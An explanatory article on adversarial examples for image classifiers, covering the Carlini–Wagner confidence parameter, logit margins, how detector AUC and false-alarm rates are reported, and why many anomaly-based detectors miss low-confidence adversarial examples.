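# Low-confidence adversarial examples: why many detectors miss them and how detectors are tested

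## Adversarial examples, detectors and the numbers that score them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. It is usually a photograph with altered pixel values that looks the same to a person but gets a different label from the classifier. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a barely perceptible change could make a deep neural network misclassify an image. The same change could also make a second network, trained on a different part of the data, misclassify it.

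Engineers first tried to build classifiers that would label the altered images correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, judged that no defence had yet managed this and that researchers had therefore turned to detection. A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a separate check that flags inputs that look tampered with. Its success depends on the attack, especially on how far the attacker has pushed the image into the wrong class.

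### Logits, probabilities and the decision boundary

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Its input is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one. Most experiments on detectors use the same few collections of pictures. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes, each 32 pixels square. ImageNet holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes and is much harder to classify.

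From the list of numbers the network computes one raw score per class, which researchers call a logit. The class with the highest logit becomes the label. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

probability of class i = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all classes j

Suppose the logits are 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "truck". The softmax turns them into probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 1.6%. These probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits, so adding ten to all three would not change them. The most useful gap is the margin, which is the top class's logit minus the runner-up's. Here the margin is 2, so "cat" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "dog".

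When the margin is zero, two classes tie for the highest score. The inputs where this happens form the decision boundary. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, each with one label, and the boundary is where the regions meet.

### Small changes that cross the boundary

Carlini and Wagner call an input natural if it was created without hostile intent, as every image in a standard test set was. An adversarial example is an input that is close to a natural one but gets a different, wrong label from the classifier. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted, which is harder, if the attacker needs a particular one, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign.

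Two measures of how close an adversarial example is to the original image are common. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number. Two changes with the same L2 distance can have very different L-infinity distances. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image shift by 0.01, the L-infinity distance is 0.01 and the L2 distance is about 0.55. If just one number shifts by 0.55, the L2 distance is still about 0.55, but the L-infinity distance is 55 times larger. Neither measure matches human eyesight exactly, but if the distance is small enough, the two pictures will look alike.

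Experimenters often set a maximum distance and call it the attacker's budget. *VoteAlign* (2026), which describes a detector for the image classifier CLIP, uses an L-infinity budget of 3/255. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and this budget lets the attacker change each value by at most 3.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation of how such small changes can affect a classifier. They started from a linear classifier, where each score is a weighted sum of the input numbers. Suppose there are n input numbers and their weights have an average size of m. If every number with a positive weight goes up by a tiny amount ε, and every number with a negative weight goes down by ε, the score rises by ε × m × n. The effect on the score grows with n, which is in the thousands or more for an image, while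 the L-infinity distance stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary and attacks that keep going

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, applies this reasoning in a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and the gradient shows how it changes with each pixel value. The attacker then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Because the method doesn't search for the decision boundary, the image may land well beyond it. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, one of the networks they attacked mislabelled 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those errors.

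Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard test of a classifier's robustness. The attacker wants the highest loss within the budget, so they keep taking steps after the label has flipped.

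*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the classifier as linear around the current image and calculates the shortest step to the nearest decision boundary. It takes that step, recalculates, and stops as soon as the label changes. Because this procedure tends to end exactly on the boundary, DeepFool lengthens the total change by 2% to cross it. The resulting changes were about a fifth the size of FGSM's, and about a tenth on ImageNet.

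*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the attack that matters most for detectors. The attack minimises the sum of the size of the change and a penalty that applies while the target class scores below the highest-scoring other class. A constant c sets the weight of the penalty, and the attacker searches for a value of c that gives success with little distortion. In the basic form, the penalty drops to zero once the target class draws level. After that, the search only shrinks the change, so the image ends up just across the decision boundary. The attacker can require a larger margin by raising a parameter called kappa.

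*EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) keeps the Carlini–Wagner penalty, including kappa, and adds a penalty on the L1 distance, which is the sum of all the absolute changes. The added penalty favours changing fewer pixels. When its weight is zero, EAD is the same as the Carlini–Wagner attack.

All of these attacks need access to the classifier's gradients, but the Boundary Attack needs only its labels. The attack, described in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, which can be pure noise. It takes small random steps, steered towards the original picture, and keeps a step only if the image stays misclassified. The image moves along the decision boundary as it gets closer to the original, so it too ends up just on the wrong side.

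*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into fixed-budget and minimum-norm families and notes that a more confident error requires a larger change to the input. FGSM and PGD use the full budget. DeepFool and the Boundary Attack stop at the decision boundary, as do Carlini–Wagner and EAD unless the attacker raises kappa. The labels in the literature can be misleading. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls fixed-budget attacks "maximum-confidence", referring to confidence in the wrong class, while *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls them "minimum-confidence", referring to confidence in the right class. The name of an attack also isn't enough to tell how confident the error will be, since PGD with a very small budget may barely cross the boundary.

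### Detectors, false alarms and AUC

A detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The score can be almost anything that tends to differ between natural and adversarial images. The threshold has to be set using natural images, because nobody knows in advance what the attacks will look like. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), for example, scores an image by counting how many internal features from a chosen set the image activates. The designers compute this count for a held-out set of clean images, pick a tolerable rate of false alarms, say 2%, and set the threshold at the value that only 2% of those images exceed.

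Two rates describe a detector's performance. If it flags 10 of 1,000 natural images and 600 of 1,000 adversarial ones, its false positive rate is 1% and its true positive rate, or catch rate, is 60%. A lower threshold for flagging images would raise both rates.

Accuracy, the share of all 2,000 images that the detector gets right, is a poor substitute because very different detectors can have the same accuracy. A detector that flags 200 of the 1,000 adversarial images and none of the 1,000 natural ones is right 1,200 times, or 60% of the time. One that flags all the adversarial images and 800 natural ones has the same accuracy. The first might be useful, but nobody would want the second, which rejects four out of five natural images.

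Many papers report the AUC, short for "area under the curve", a single figure that doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUC is the chance that a random adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a random natural one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

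A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 natural images, perhaps unusually blurry ones, score higher than every adversarial image, and that the other 950 score lower than every adversarial image. A randomly chosen adversarial image then scores higher than a randomly chosen natural one 95% of the time, so the AUC is 0.95. If the detector is allowed 1% false alarms, only ten natural images may exceed the threshold, so the threshold has to be above every adversarial image's score and the detector catches none of them. If it is allowed 5%, it catches all 1,000 adversarial images.

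Real detectors can behave similarly. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested several on batches of 1,000 natural and 1,000 adversarial images. One was the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's internal activations lie from those typical of each class. Another was their own ML-LOO, which blanks out pixels one at a time and measures how widely the effects on the network vary. The table gives their results against the Carlini–Wagner attack, with the invented detector in the first row. ResNet and DenseNet are neural network designs, and CIFAR-100 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

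| Detector and classifier | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% | Caught at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis, CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.945 | 0% | 52% | 80% |
| Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.962 | 57% | 95% | 95% |
| Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.966 | 48% | 91% | 94% |
| ML-LOO, CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.977 | 33% | 84% | 98% |

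On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, ML-LOO has the higher AUC, but the Mahalanobis detector catches more adversarial examples at a 1% false positive rate. The better choice depends on how many false positives the operator can tolerate, which is usually few. A service that handles a million natural images a day would get 10,000 false positives at a 1% rate and 100,000 at 10%. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask designers to report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

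The detection rate also depends on which altered images are counted as adversarial. Attacks sometimes fail, and the classifier still labels the altered image correctly. *VoteAlign* computes its detection rates only on images that the classifier labeled correctly before the change and incorrectly after it.

### What the attacker knows

These rates mean little without a statement of what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker targets only the classifier and does not know that a detector is present. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector, with all its parameters, and searches for an image that fools the classifier and evades the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in use and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker can train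 a substitute on similar data and attack that, and the resulting images often work on the original detector as well.

A detector-unaware attack targets only the classifier, while a detector-aware attack also takes the detector into account. The detector-unaware test is the easiest to pass, and a detector that fails it will fail the others too. This test is still common. For example, *VoteAlign* optimises its attacks only to fool the classifier, then runs the detectors on the resulting images.

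Even this easy test can give opposite results depending on how far the images cross the decision boundary. Yang and colleagues trained the Mahalanobis detector for a CIFAR-10 ResNet on Carlini–Wagner images that crossed the boundary by varying amounts, then tested it on new ones. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 51% of the images that were far past the boundary but only 1% of those that had just crossed it. Both tests used the same classifier and the same attack, apart from the attack's kappa setting.

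## What low and high confidence mean for a misclassified input

The Carlini–Wagner attack produced both the images that the Mahalanobis detector caught half the time and the ones it almost never caught, using different values of kappa. Kappa is a parameter in the function that the attack minimises, and its role there explains why changing it affects detection so much.

### The Carlini–Wagner objective

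For a chosen target class, the attack searches for the image with the smallest value of

(L2 distance from the original)² + c × loss

where

loss = max(highest other logit − target logit, −kappa)

Minimizing the squared distance keeps the altered image close to the original. The loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score, but it can't fall below −kappa. It is positive when another class scores higher than the target, zero at a tie and negative when the target scores highest.

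Suppose the rival's logit is 5 and the target's is 3. If kappa is 0, the loss starts at 2 and falls as the image moves towards the target class. It reaches zero when the two logits are equal and falls no further, so the search settles at the boundary, just on the target's side. If kappa is 5, the loss keeps falling until the target leads by 5, so the search ends near that margin and requires a larger change to the image.

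Carlini and Wagner find the weight c by binary search. If c is too small, the image keeps its old label, and if it is too large, the image ends up further from the original than necessary. Notation varies between papers. Yang and colleagues, for example, use c for the confidence setting and α for the weight.

Software often uses a slightly different loss. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a library of attacks, gives it as max(highest other logit − target logit + kappa, 0). This is the same loss with kappa added, so the same image minimises it, but it is zero exactly when the target logit exceeds every other logit by at least kappa. For an untargeted attack, the library replaces the difference with the true class's logit minus the highest other logit.

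Carlini and Wagner call adversarial examples made with kappa = 0 low-confidence, and those made with larger values high-confidence. The terms are also useful for other attacks if they refer to the final image's margin. A low-confidence adversarial example is then any misclassified input whose margin for the wrong class is close to zero, and a high-confidence one has a large margin.

An image at kappa = 0 is only just misclassified. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), any slight further change may undo the misclassification. Even saving the file can undo it, because the search treats pixel values as continuous and an image file stores them as whole numbers. Earlier attacks made bigger changes, so this rounding could be ignored, but Carlini and Wagner found that it sometimes spoiled their images. They repaired those images by adjusting one pixel value at a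 time.

An attacker might want a larger margin so that the image also fools a network they can't inspect. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data, attacked one and tried the images on the other. The share of images that also fooled the second network rose steadily as kappa increased from 0 to 20, reaching nearly 100% at 20.

### From margin to probability

When two classes hold nearly all the probability, the margin fixes the top class's share. With logits a and b, the softmax gives the top class e^a / (e^a + e^b). Dividing above and below by e^a leaves

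p = 1 / (1 + e^−margin)

| Margin | Probability of the top class | Runner-up's probability divided by the top's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

As the logit margin grows from 4 to 10, the probability rises by less than 0.02. Past a margin of about 17, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1, so it stops changing even if the attack continues to raise the margin. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) demonstrated this in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* by altering a picture of an arctic fox until an ImageNet classifier labelled it "radio", then continuing the attack. Versions with a top logit of about 100, 500 and 4,000 all had a probability of 1, although no natural image in the ImageNet validation set reached a logit above about 52. Such over-optimised examples are easy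 to detect from their logits, but their probabilities look the same as those of any other confident error.

Two other scales avoid the crowding near 1. One is −log(1 − p), which is about 4.02 at a margin of 4 and 10.00 at a margin of 10, so it nearly equals the margin for confident predictions. It must be computed from the logits, because a p that has been rounded to 1 gives infinity. The other is the runner-up's probability divided by the top class's. This ratio equals e^−margin regardless of the other classes' logits, because the softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total. For example, a ratio of 0.25 corresponds to a margin of ln 4, or about 1.39. Some classifiers give no prediction when the ratio is too close to 1.

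The attack also works better on logits. Carlini and Wagner followed straight lines from original images to their adversarial versions and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly. The probability therefore follows an S-curve, nearly flat at the start and steep around the boundary. For one loss built on probabilities, the slope at the original image was about half a million times smaller than at the nearest adversarial example. No single value of c, the weight that balances the loss against the distance term, works for the whole path, because a value large enough to start changing the image is far too large near the boundary.

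### Why kappa does not carry over between classifiers

A classifier's logits have no fixed scale. Multiplying them all by ten makes every logit margin ten times larger but leaves the predicted labels and decision boundaries unchanged.

Defensive distillation, an early defence that Carlini and Wagner broke, produces almost exactly this effect. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, in their case 100, and removes the division when the network is deployed. The network learns to compensate with larger logits. Their absolute values summed to 5.8 on average in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. A margin can't exceed that sum, so a kappa of 10 requires a larger margin than the ordinary network gives a typical image, but equals only about 2% of the distilled network's sum.

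One remedy is the difference-of-logits ratio, which divides the margin between the true class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) includes it among its loss functions. For a correctly classified image with logits 5, 3 and 1, the size of the ratio is 2/4, and it stays the same if every logit is multiplied by 100.

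Networks' margins can also differ for reasons other than the scale of their logits. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) describes a training method that raised a ResNet-50's typical margin on CIFAR-100 by 58% while the overall size of its logits rose by only 5%. Correcting for logit size would leave most of that difference. A kappa of 10 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the same classifier's margins on natural images.

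The same weight c also doesn't produce the same distortion on every network. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) ran the attack with c set to 0.4 on two defended networks. It moved images by an L2 distance of 0.63 on one and 0.57 on the other.

### Confidence, boundary distance and perturbation size

Researchers often describe an adversarial example as "strong" or "far from the boundary" without saying which of four quantities they measured. The probability and the margin come from the classifier's output, while perturbation size and boundary distance are distances between images. Perturbation size is the distance between the original image and the altered one. Boundary distance is measured from the altered image, and *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the size of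 the smallest change that would alter the classifier's decision.

When there are many classes, probability and margin can rank two images in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives one class a logit of 5 for the first image and the other 999 a logit of 0. The margin is 5, but the top class gets a probability of only 13% because the other 999 classes share the rest. If two classes tie far above the others for the second image, each gets about 50%, so the top probability is higher than for the first image even though the margin is zero.

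The margin also doesn't show how large the logits are. Ozbulak and colleagues also pushed images towards two wrong classes at once. Both logits grew very large while the top probability stayed around 0.6, a logit margin of only about 0.4. These are still low-confidence examples by the definition used here, but they fooled a second network increasingly often as the attack continued. *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) gives a related reason to keep the raw logits. The largest and smallest logits together separated most correctly classified MNIST digits from FGSM images and other misclassified inputs, but this separation disappeared after the softmax.

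Distillation can increase a network's margins far more than its boundary distances. It made the logits about 80 times larger, but the average distance that Carlini and Wagner needed to reach a target class on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.33 to 0.60. Margin and boundary distance can also rank images differently within one network. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the two rankings on natural test images for 32 networks that had been through adversarial training (training on attacked images). The rank correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.85. At 0.85, the two rankings match on which of two images is nearer the boundary about 92% of the time, and at 0.28 about 64%. All but two of the networks scored at least 0.68, so the margin is usually a fair guide to boundary distance on networks of this kind.

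A network can assign an image a very high probability even when the image is close to a decision boundary. The distilled network is the clearest example. For most natural images, it gave one class such a high probability that the others rounded to zero, yet an invisible change could give an image any label the attacker chose. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner could reach any chosen label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of 1 on the scale from 0 to 255.

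**Perturbation size and boundary distance.** An adversarial example can never be further from the boundary than it is from the original image. The original has a different label, so a straight line back to it must cross a boundary. A high-confidence example with a tiny perturbation is therefore very close to the boundary in pixel space, and "far past the boundary" can only describe its logits. A large perturbation doesn't guarantee a large distance from the boundary, though. If the Boundary Attack is stopped early, for example, the image still looks mostly like noise but is almost exactly on the boundary between two labels.

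The size of a perturbation does not determine how confident the resulting error is. At kappa = 0, the Carlini–Wagner attack moved MNIST digits by an average of 1.76 and CIFAR-10 images by 0.33, yet both ended with margins near zero. Differences like this come largely from the kind of image. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows a colour photograph that was misclassified after a very small FGSM perturbation, and a handwritten digit that kept its label until the perturbation was at least 50 times stronger. A perturbation too small to see can also make a model assign very high probability to the wrong label, as PGD perturbations regularly do.

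### Where the attacks fall, and what a PGD budget does

Each attack has a setting that affects the final margin, but the attacker chooses the margin directly only in the Carlini–Wagner and EAD attacks.

| Attack | What controls the margin | Where a successful image usually ends |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner or EAD, kappa = 0 | kappa | Margin near zero |
| Carlini–Wagner or EAD, larger kappa | kappa | Margin of about kappa |
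| DeepFool | The 2% overshoot | Margin near zero |
| Boundary Attack | Nothing directly | Margin near zero |
| FGSM | Step size | Anywhere, since it takes one step without checking |
| PGD | Budget and number of steps | Usually a large margin, which grows with the budget |

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, show how quickly the confidence of PGD's adversarial examples rises with the perturbation budget. They attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with ten steps of PGD and tested a detector that treated images with a lower top probability as more suspicious. Its AUC was 0.370 at an L-infinity budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector usually rated natural images as more suspicious than attacked ones. An attacked image was more confident than a random natural one 63% of the time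 at the smallest budget and almost 98% of the time at the largest. Experimenters who raise the budget therefore also raise the confidence, even if they don't intend to.

They are also making the perturbation bigger, so the results alone can't show which change a detector responded to. In the same experiment, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC rose from 0.723 to 0.875 as the perturbation grew from 2/255 to 8/255. That rise might be due to the more extreme logits or to the heavier alteration of the images.

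Switching to kappa doesn't remove the problem, because the target's logit rises roughly in step with the distance travelled, so each extra unit of margin requires some extra distance. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of attacks and defences, high-confidence attacks generally make larger changes. A cleaner comparison fixes the perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues point out that the Carlini–Wagner loss can also generate images at different confidence levels under an L-infinity limit. The limit is the same for every image, but the low-confidence ones may not use all of it, so the experimenter still needs to measure the perturbations.

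### Natural images near the boundary

Because many attacks stop at the decision boundary, a detector could flag any input close to it, but this would also flag the many natural images that lie there.

Of the 1,000 natural images Kalita and Singh tested, only about 600 had a top probability of at least 0.90, which is a logit margin of about 2.2 when two classes dominate. A detector that flagged everything below that level would raise a false alarm on most of the other 400. To reach a 1% false positive rate, it would have to lower the cut-off until only ten natural images fell below it, and an adversarial example just above the cut-off would then pass.

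Checking whether a prediction survives a small disturbance has trouble with the same images. Kalita and Singh made mild changes to natural CIFAR-10 pictures and found that saving them as JPEGs at quality 75 changed 21.7% of the labels, rotating them by two degrees changed 9.8%, and making them 10% brighter changed 2.8%. Their networks were older ImageNet models with only a new final layer trained for CIFAR-10, and they labelled 84% to 88% of the test images correctly, so a better classifier might well change its labels less often. The size of the disturbance in pixels was a poor guide to how many labels changed, since brightening altered the pixel values about twice as much as JPEG compression did.

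The margin was a better predictor of which labels would change. Kalita and Singh prove that a disturbance can change an image's label only if the margin is at most √2 times the straight-line distance the logits move. If the logits move by 1, an image with a margin above 1.42 must keep its label. The logits of small-margin images moved about as far as those of other images, but most of the label changes occurred in small-margin images because a smaller move could change their labels.

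Measuring distance to the decision boundary directly would not solve this problem. Ngnawé and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training. It labelled about 82% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 37% were both labelled correctly and robust to changes of up to 8/255. The other 45% were labelled correctly but lay within 8/255 of a boundary, so a threshold set at that distance would flag all of them. On a network without adversarial training, nearly every natural image is that close. The margin-based method that Ngnawé and colleagues used did flag the adversarial examples they generated, but it also flagged the vulnerable natural images. The score measures only distance to the boundary, so an image just on the wrong side gets the same value as one just on the right side.

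## Why detectors of unusual features miss errors near the decision boundary

Many designers have looked for traces of an attack rather than measuring an image's distance to the decision boundary. These traces may be odd patterns in the pixels or odd activations, which are the numbers that the network's internal units output for an image. The detector compares these features with those of natural images and flags the image if they differ too much.

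There is a simple argument that such a detector will miss low-confidence adversarial examples:

1. The detector's score measures how unusual an input's pixels or activations are.
2. Pixels and activations become more unusual as an attack pushes the input further past the decision boundary.
3. The threshold must be high enough to spare nearly all natural inputs, and some of those are unusual too.
4. Therefore, an attack that stops just past the boundary leaves the input below the threshold.

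The conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises imply that the score rises along the attack's path, but it could already exceed the detector's threshold when the path crosses the boundary. In that case, the detector would catch low-confidence examples as well. Whether this happens depends on the detector, the dataset and the attack.

### A two-feature example

A hypothetical classifier computes two features, u and v, from each input. It chooses the label using only u, assigning class A if u is negative and class B if u is positive. For natural inputs, both features are normally distributed within each class, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of u is −4 for class A and 4 for class B, while the mean of v is 0 for both. An attacker starts from a typical class A input, with u = −4 and v = 0, and increases u. Each unit increase in u also adds 0.5 to v.

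Suppose the detector checks only v. For 1% of natural inputs, v is more than 2.58 away from zero, so a threshold of 2.58 gives a 1% false positive rate. When the attacker reaches the boundary at u = 0, they have moved four units and v is 2. This is below the threshold, so the detector doesn't flag the input, even though the slightest further push changes the label. If the attacker continues to u = 4, v reaches 4 and the detector flags the input. Real attacks start from many inputs, some of them already unusual. If the starting points vary as much as natural inputs do, this detector catches about 30% of the attacks that stop at the boundary and about 90% of those that continue to u = 4.

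A detector does much better if it uses both features, for example by computing the squared distance from the mean of the predicted class. This distance exceeds 9.21 for only 1% of natural inputs. It is (0 − 4)² + 2² = 20 at the boundary and 0² + 4² = 16 at u = 4, so the detector flags both inputs. The input at the boundary gets the higher score because its u is four standard deviations from the mean of either class, even though its v is still fairly normal.

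The second premise fails for this detector. As the attacker moves into class B, u becomes more typical of that class and v becomes less typical. At first the change in u has the larger effect on the squared distance, so the distance falls from 20 to a minimum of 12.8 at u = 2.4 before rising.

The detector's success also depends on the wide gap between the classes. Suppose the means were instead at u = −2 and u = 2, so that about 2% of natural inputs fell on the wrong side of the boundary. An attack that stopped at the boundary would then score 2² + 1² = 5 and escape detection. An attack that continued to u = 4 would score 2² + 3² = 13.

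| Class means | Attack stops at | v | Flagged using v alone? | Squared distance | Flagged using both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = −4 and 4 | u = 0 | 2 | No | 20 | Yes |
| u = −4 and 4 | u = 4 | 4 | Yes | 16 | Yes |
| u = −2 and 2 | u = 0 | 1 | No | 5 | No |
| u = −2 and 2 | u = 4 | 3 | Yes | 13 | Yes |

A detector misses low-confidence adversarial examples if it doesn't measure the feature that makes them unusual, or if many natural inputs share that feature, as natural images near the decision boundary do.

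### SafetyNet's activation codes

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) made an early version of the argument in *SafetyNet*. Their detector takes the activations in a late layer of the classifier and reduces each one to a single bit, using a threshold, or to one of four levels. The resulting values form the image's code. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, compares this code with stored codes from natural and adversarial images. The influence of a stored code at distance d on the result is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ is a constant, so only similar codes have much influence. Lu and colleagues expected adversarial images to produce combinations of active units that natural images rarely produce.

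Lu and colleagues tested the detector on a CIFAR-10 ResNet and on VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. Adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence tended to have more abnormal activations and were easier to detect. DeepFool's images were hard to detect because the attack changes an image just enough to flip the label. Lu and colleagues argued that the detector would catch these images much more easily if DeepFool ran for more steps and raised the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. They also had the system reject low-confidence predictions.

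On ImageNet, Lu and colleagues compared the ordinary attack with a top-5 version, which had to reach a label outside the classifier's five highest-ranked labels for the original image. The ordinary attack can succeed by switching between two similar dog breeds, while the top-5 attack has to find a less plausible label. The detector did much better against the top-5 attack, and they attributed this to the larger changes that attack required.

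Higher confidence is probably not the main reason for that improvement. Lu and colleagues report the confidence of both versions only for a separate test, in which the attacks were also designed to evade the detector. In that test, 45% of the ordinary DeepFool images fooled both the classifier and the detector, compared with 30% of the top-5 images. The ratio of the runner-up's probability to the top class's averaged 0.77 for the ordinary images and 0.51 for the top-5 images. Those ratios correspond to margins of about 0.3 and 0.7, so both versions produced low-confidence errors. The top-5 images were further from their originals, but they were not far past the boundary they finally crossed.

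### What happens to activations past the boundary

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, tested the second premise more directly. Their detector compares an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of the training images in the predicted class. It computes

density = average of exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ²) over those training images

where a is the new image's activations, b is a training image's activations and σ controls how quickly the contribution fades with distance. A low density means that few training images of that class have similar activations. A threshold on the density turns this into a detector.

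Each image was attacked with two versions of the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small FGSM steps, much like PGD. One version stopped as soon as the label changed, while the other ran for a fixed number of steps and ended well past the boundary. The table shows how often the attacked image had a lower density than its original. The last column gives the AUC of a detector that combines density with a measure of how much the prediction varies when random units are switched off.

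| Dataset | Where BIM stopped | Average L2 change | Density lower than original's | AUC of combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | At the boundary | 0.48 | 76.4% | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | Well past it | 2.14 | 98.8% | 0.954 |
| MNIST | At the boundary | 2.62 | 98.0% | 0.972 |
| MNIST | Well past it | 5.37 | 90.5% | 0.821 |

The CIFAR-10 results fit the argument, but the MNIST results show the opposite pattern. The digits that had only just crossed the boundary were more likely to have a reduced density, and the combined detector separated them better from the unattacked images. Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through the attack and found that the density for the wrong class rose with each step. The digits were moving towards typical members of that class, as u did in the two-feature example.

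Carlini and Wagner concluded that the density score could not work on CIFAR-10, although it did detect their attack on MNIST. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they found the closest adversarial example and compared its density with the original's. The adversarial example had the higher density 80% of the time, so the detector usually rated it as more natural than the original. This 80% is not directly an AUC, because they compared each adversarial image with its own original and not with a random natural image.

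Feinman and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite for a Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, with the density falling in 92.4% of cases. But the two teams used different networks and different versions of the attack. Feinman and colleagues used the L0 version, which tries to change as few pixels as possible but may change each one a lot, and the average L2 change was 2.70. Carlini and Wagner minimised the L2 distance itself, and the average on their undefended CIFAR-10 network was only 0.17. This roughly 16-fold difference in size could easily explain the disagreement.

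### How natural variation sets the threshold

The third premise, about natural images, explains some of the differences between datasets. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector based on principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered from those along which natural images vary most to those along which they vary least. Adversarial MNIST digits had far more weight on the last patterns than natural digits did, even though the attack made the smallest change it could.

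The test worked on MNIST because natural digits sit in the middle of the image, so the pixels around the edge are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 patterns accounted for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set. An attack that makes some border pixels slightly grey therefore stands out, however small the change. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such blank border, and their natural variation hid the traces of the same attack, so the test found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images.

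Detectors that examine activations had similar trouble. One used a second neural network to examine the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 ResNet and caught 99% of the images from FGSM and another simple attack. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% at a false positive rate of 28%. The first stage of another detector, which applied principal component analysis to the activations, caught 56% on CIFAR-10 against the same attack, at a false positive rate of 40%. That detector had reportedly caught 80% of the images from an older attack on ImageNet with no false positives.

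Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, accepted this limit from the start. Their detector treats the top logit as the unusual feature and flags an image only if that logit is higher than natural images ever produce. For each class, they collect the top logits of correctly classified training images and find the quartiles Q1 and Q3, the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the logits fall. The threshold is

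Q3 + k × (Q3 − Q1)

If Q1 is 10, Q3 is 14 and k is 3, the threshold is 26. With k at 3, the detector flagged at most 0.07% of natural images on any network tested. With a larger k, such as 4.9 on CIFAR-10, it flagged no natural images in the training or test sets.

This detector can catch only over-optimised examples. A low-confidence example usually has an ordinary top logit, so it passes. Ozbulak and colleagues describe the method as a first check that takes little computation and say that it can't identify all adversarial examples alone. An attacker who knows about the detector can keep the top logit below the threshold.

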